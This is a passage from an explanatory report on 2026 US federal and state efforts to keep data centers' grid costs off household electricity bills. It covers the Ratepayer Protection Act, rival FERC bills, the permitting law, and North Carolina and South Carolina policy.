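States would have to consider the standard but not adopt it. Each state commission would have one year from the bill becoming law to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years from enactment to decide. The same deadlines would apply to utilities whose rates no state commission sets, mostly cooperatives and publicly owned utilities.

PURPA requires public notice, a hearing and a written decision based on the evidence. A commission that rejects a federal standard has to publish its reasons. This process gives a consumer group a chance to put a utility's cost figures on the record, but the commission can still decide that the standard doesn't suit its state.

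Congress has a legal reason to require only that states consider a standard, rather than adopt it. The Supreme Court upheld PURPA in 1982 partly because states only had to consider its standards. Congress can regulate electricity sales itself, but it generally cannot order state officials to run a federal program. A mandatory rule would probably have to go through a federal agency such as FERC.

The bill also has a broad exemption. A state would not have to do anything further for a utility if it had already adopted a comparable standard, if its regulators had held a proceeding to consider one, or if its legislature had voted on one, whether for or against. Half the states already have at least one large-load tariff, so many of the utilities that data centers use most would probably be exempt.

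Many small cooperatives would be exempt for another reason. PURPA's rate provisions apply only to utilities that sell more than 500 million kWh a year to final customers. A 100 MW data center running at 80% of its capacity uses about 700 million kWh a year, so a small cooperative might come under the law only after its data center had opened.

Allison Clements, a FERC commissioner from 2020 to 2024, called the bill a useful expression of support for what states were already doing, but expected its direct effect to be "more limited," as reported in Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" the move to large-load tariffs, according to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026). The exemptions support both judgments. The bill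 would matter most to a mid-sized utility in a state that had not yet dealt with the issue.

### From a unanimous committee to a blocked vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52–0 on 21 July, two days before the White House expanded the pledge. Just before the vote, committee leaders narrowed the definition to data centers. The original definition would have covered any project of at least 100 MW.

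The Data Center Coalition dropped its support for the bill because of the change. Its president, Josh Levi, objected that the new version would "single out the data center industry" and leave households exposed to costs from other growing industries (Davidson 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). Microsoft and Google had endorsed the original version and did not publicly change their positions. Steelmakers and other large industrial users welcomed the new version.

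Levi's objection has some merit, but the sponsors gained allies by leaving other industries out, and a state could still write a rule based on size.

The full House passed the bill 417 to 3 on 16 September, with Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez voting no. Evans had told the House that the country needed data centers to compete with China but could not build them at the expense of people struggling with their electric bills.

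The next day, Husted tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but requires that no senator object. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected. He wanted "real legislation, with real teeth," and offered his own bill with mandatory requirements, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, then blocked Heinrich's bill.

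On 30 September, a Senate vote to take up the House bill failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that the Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of wanting to deny his party a win before the election, while the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and "another hollow messaging bill." Schumer said data centers should have to pay "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim."

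Both parties had an election in mind. Husted was in a close race with Sherrod Brown, who had attacked him for supporting data centers in the past, and Evans and Castor also had competitive races.

Husted claimed that it would lower electricity prices and that "no other options remain." The first claim has little support. The standard would prevent some future costs from reaching households, but it would not reduce existing ones, and a state could take two years to consider the standard and then reject it. Schumer's case was stronger, although a public hearing and a written decision have some value where regulators have not examined the issue. The Democrats' best argument was that a weak law might reduce the pressure for a strong one.

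### Stronger bills in Congress

Most of the rival bills would give the job to FERC instead of asking the states to think about it.

Heinrich's GRID Savings Act would give FERC authority over how very large customers connect to the grid. FERC would have to issue a final rule on cost allocation, payment and financial security for all utilities that own transmission, according to a summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Customers could pay for upgrades and receive reliable transmission service in return.

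His bill would be more binding than H.R. 9340, but narrower. Latitude Media points out that it covers only transmission and has a higher size threshold, while H.R. 9340 also covers power plants and local distribution. Generation is a much larger part of most household bills than transmission, so even a strict transmission rule would leave out most of the cost. The outlet also expected the bill to reopen disputes over where FERC's authority ends and the states' begins.

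Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio went further in a bill he introduced on 20 March. It would let FERC regulate the retail rates of data centers above 50 MW, make them pay the full cost of grid upgrades and add penalties, according to a summary on the legislative tracking site congress.wiki (2026). For these customers, the bill would reverse the division of authority Congress set in 1935. Households would get a single national rule, but states would lose control over some of their largest customers, and a weak decision by FERC would affect the whole country.

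Other proposals include:

- Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (2026), which would require a final FERC rule on connecting large customers.
- The Power for the People Act, under which FERC would make data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they require. Data centers that bring their own new power plants and batteries would get priority in connecting, according to the Office of Rep. Tonko.
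- A bill by Representative Byron Donalds of Florida to make data centers get their energy and water from independent sources, which Davidson also reported.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress took a different approach after the November elections. Republicans had lost heavily, and anger over data centers and electricity prices had helped elect Democrats who promised to restrain them, the Associated Press reported in *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (ABC News, 2026). The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House gave final approval by 1 December, and Trump signed the bill two days later, according to *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (White House, 2026).

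The law mainly speeds up federal approval of power plants, transmission lines, pipelines and other projects. Heinrich, who had objected to the House bill as too weak, was one of the law's four main authors, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). Schumer was among the 15 Democrats who voted for it. Their support may mean that they found its data center provisions stronger than the House bill's, but they had other reasons to vote for it. Sheldon Whitehouse, another of its authors, mainly wanted more renewable energy.

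News reports describe the data center provisions in quite different terms:

- They make sure that data centers pay for the energy they use, according to the Associated Press.
- They force AI companies to pay their grid costs, according to Lavelle (2026), in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*.
- They ensure that new AI data centers will not increase consumers' bills, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026).

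The last is by far the broadest, because it would also cover higher market prices. How much the law protects households will depend on which costs it covers, who has to write the rules and whether states can decline to apply them.

Faster permits could also affect bills. In the earlier example of late new supply, opening the plants a year sooner would save existing customers $4.7 billion, provided data centers did not also arrive sooner. Opponents fear that they will. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called the law a major boost to the AI boom. Faster permits also would not shorten the wait for gas turbines.

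H.R. 9340 will lapse as a separate bill on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless the Senate passes it first. Some Democrats had wanted to delay any energy law until the new Congress, where their party will be stronger. They could still propose a mandatory rule on data centers' costs then, but it would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### North Carolina asks Duke to repeat its promise

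North Carolina Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson, both Democrats who had not signed the pledge, made the clearest attempt to turn it into an obligation. On 23 July, the day Duke Energy joined, they asked the company to make the same promise to the North Carolina Utilities Commission. "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," Jackson said (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy*).

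They wanted a large-load tariff that the commission could enforce. Stein also asked for a program that would let data centers choose and pay for their own power plants, according to Carolina Journal, a news outlet run by the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank.

Duke agreed with the principle but pointed to its own contracts. It announced a framework called Customer Protection Plus, under which it studies each data center's effect on the grid before connecting it. The contracts can require data centers to pay for their connections, provide financial security, pay termination charges and accept temporary power cuts during emergencies. Duke said data centers would bring its existing customers billions of dollars in benefits.

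Such contracts bind the data center once it signs, so they are worth much more than the pledge. But Duke negotiates them one at a time, and the framework is a company policy that Duke can change. A tariff would give every large customer the same minimum terms, and Duke would need the commission's approval to weaken them.

Duke had already taken a step toward a tariff earlier that week, when its larger North Carolina utility, Duke Energy Carolinas, reached a proposed settlement of its rate case with the commission's consumer staff and other parties. The settlement would require the utility to take part in a fast-track process to develop rates for data centers and other large customers. It doesn't set a particular price or minimum charge, and the commission has to approve it before it takes effect. The parties reached the settlement before Duke signed the pledge, so the pledge is unlikely to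 have been the main cause.

Jackson refused to join the settlement because he thought the rate increase was still too high. His office calculated that household rates would rise by about 9.5% over two years, adding nearly $14 to a $144 monthly bill. Duke put the average increase at 3.7% a year, which comes to about 7.5% over two years. That average includes industrial customers, whose rates would rise by less. Duke's other utility in the state, Duke Energy Progress, was seeking about 15% more from households, and Jackson's office asked the commission to create a separate class for data centers there too.

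In June, the state House passed its version of Senate Bill 730, which would make large data centers cover certain energy and infrastructure costs, but the Senate did not agree to the House's changes. Lawmakers did end a sales tax exemption on the electricity data centers use, which raises money for the state but does not change how Duke's costs are divided.

### Florida, South Carolina and the states that signed

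Florida Governor Ron DeSantis did not sign the pledge, but in May he signed a law on data centers' energy costs. It will remain in force when his successor takes office in January 2027. The governors' addendum does not bind later governors, since each signer promised only to act in their own position. Several signers, including Brian Kemp of Georgia, Mike DeWine of Ohio and Henry McMaster of South Carolina, also leave office that month.

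In South Carolina, by contrast, Governor McMaster signed the pledge, but neither of the state's two main data center bills had become law as of 5 August, according to *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill* by AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. The stricter bill, H. 5215, would bar utilities from recovering a large customer's incremental costs from any other customer class. The commission would have to approve each contract, and the customer would have to provide financial security and make minimum payments for at least 20 years. The other bill, S. 867, would create a broader permit system in which data centers bear "reasonable" infrastructure costs.

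A 2025 state law already gives households some protection. Before the largest projects can get a special economic development rate, regulators must find that the parties have taken steps to "avoid or reduce" subsidies from other customers. AARP notes that this may be weaker than a ban, because a utility could reduce a subsidy without eliminating it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time the legislature meets in January 2027, because bills do not carry over.

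Tennessee is the clearest example of a signing state with new rates after July, but TVA, not the governor, set them in August. In Indiana, whose governor also signed, the commission approved Google's contract with AES in October. Officials had started work on both before the July expansion, so neither shows that a governor's signature produced a new rule.

### How the instruments compare

The table leaves out the permitting law, which is only days old and which no regulator has yet applied.

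| Instrument | Who is bound | What they must do | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Nobody, legally | Companies pay for new power, lines and reserved capacity | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| H.R. 9340 (stalled) | State commissions and larger cooperatives and public utilities | Consider a full-cost standard within two years | State courts | Regulators must take up the standard in a later rate case |
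| GRID Savings Act (proposed) | Utilities that own transmission, and their very large customers | Follow a FERC rule on who pays for transmission upgrades | FERC | FERC can order changes and impose fines |
| Landsman's bill (proposed) | Data centers above 50 MW | Pay the full cost of grid upgrades | FERC | Penalties |
| Florida's 2026 law | Utilities | Keep data centers' energy costs off other customers' bills, as DeSantis described it | State commission | The commission can reject the rate |
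| South Carolina's H. 5215 (not passed) | Utilities and large customers | Keep incremental costs out of other customers' rates, with 20 years of minimum payments | State commission | The commission can reject the rate or contract |
| Approved tariff or contract | The utility and the data center | Charge and pay the agreed amounts | State commission | The utility can use the collateral or sue |

A general ban on cost shifting is harder to enforce than a minimum payment. To find a breach of the ban, a commission has to work out which costs the data center caused, and the utility holds most of the data. Anyone with the accounts can check whether a company has made 20 years of payments. South Carolina's H. 5215 combines a ban with minimum payments, so the payments would still protect households if the commission misjudged the cause of a cost.

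A law and a tariff work best together. A tariff collects the money, but a later commission can loosen it. A law is harder to change and can require every utility in the state to have a tariff.

### Pausing construction instead

New York's one-year ban on building large data centers limits electricity demand instead of dividing its cost. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favors both a national moratorium and the Ratepayer Protection Act. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 people in late August, 65% said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, Roll Call reported.

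The best reason for a pause is that new rules usually exempt existing contracts, as AEP Ohio's and Dominion's tariffs did. If a state stops new projects until its rules are ready, fewer data centers can lock in the old terms. A pause also gives power plants and lines time to catch up with demand. AEP Ohio's pause on new agreements worked roughly this way, but the tariff took about two years to put in place, so New York's one-year pause may be too short unless regulators move faster.

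The case against a pause is that it stops good projects along with bad ones, including some that would have lowered other customers' bills or brought a town jobs and tax revenue. Developers may also move to a neighboring state. Husted warned the Senate that if people believed every data center would raise their bills, communities would reject projects and China would gain ground. He was arguing for the Ratepayer Protection Act, but his point applies to any rule that makes data centers pay, because more households will ask for a pause if they don't trust the rule.
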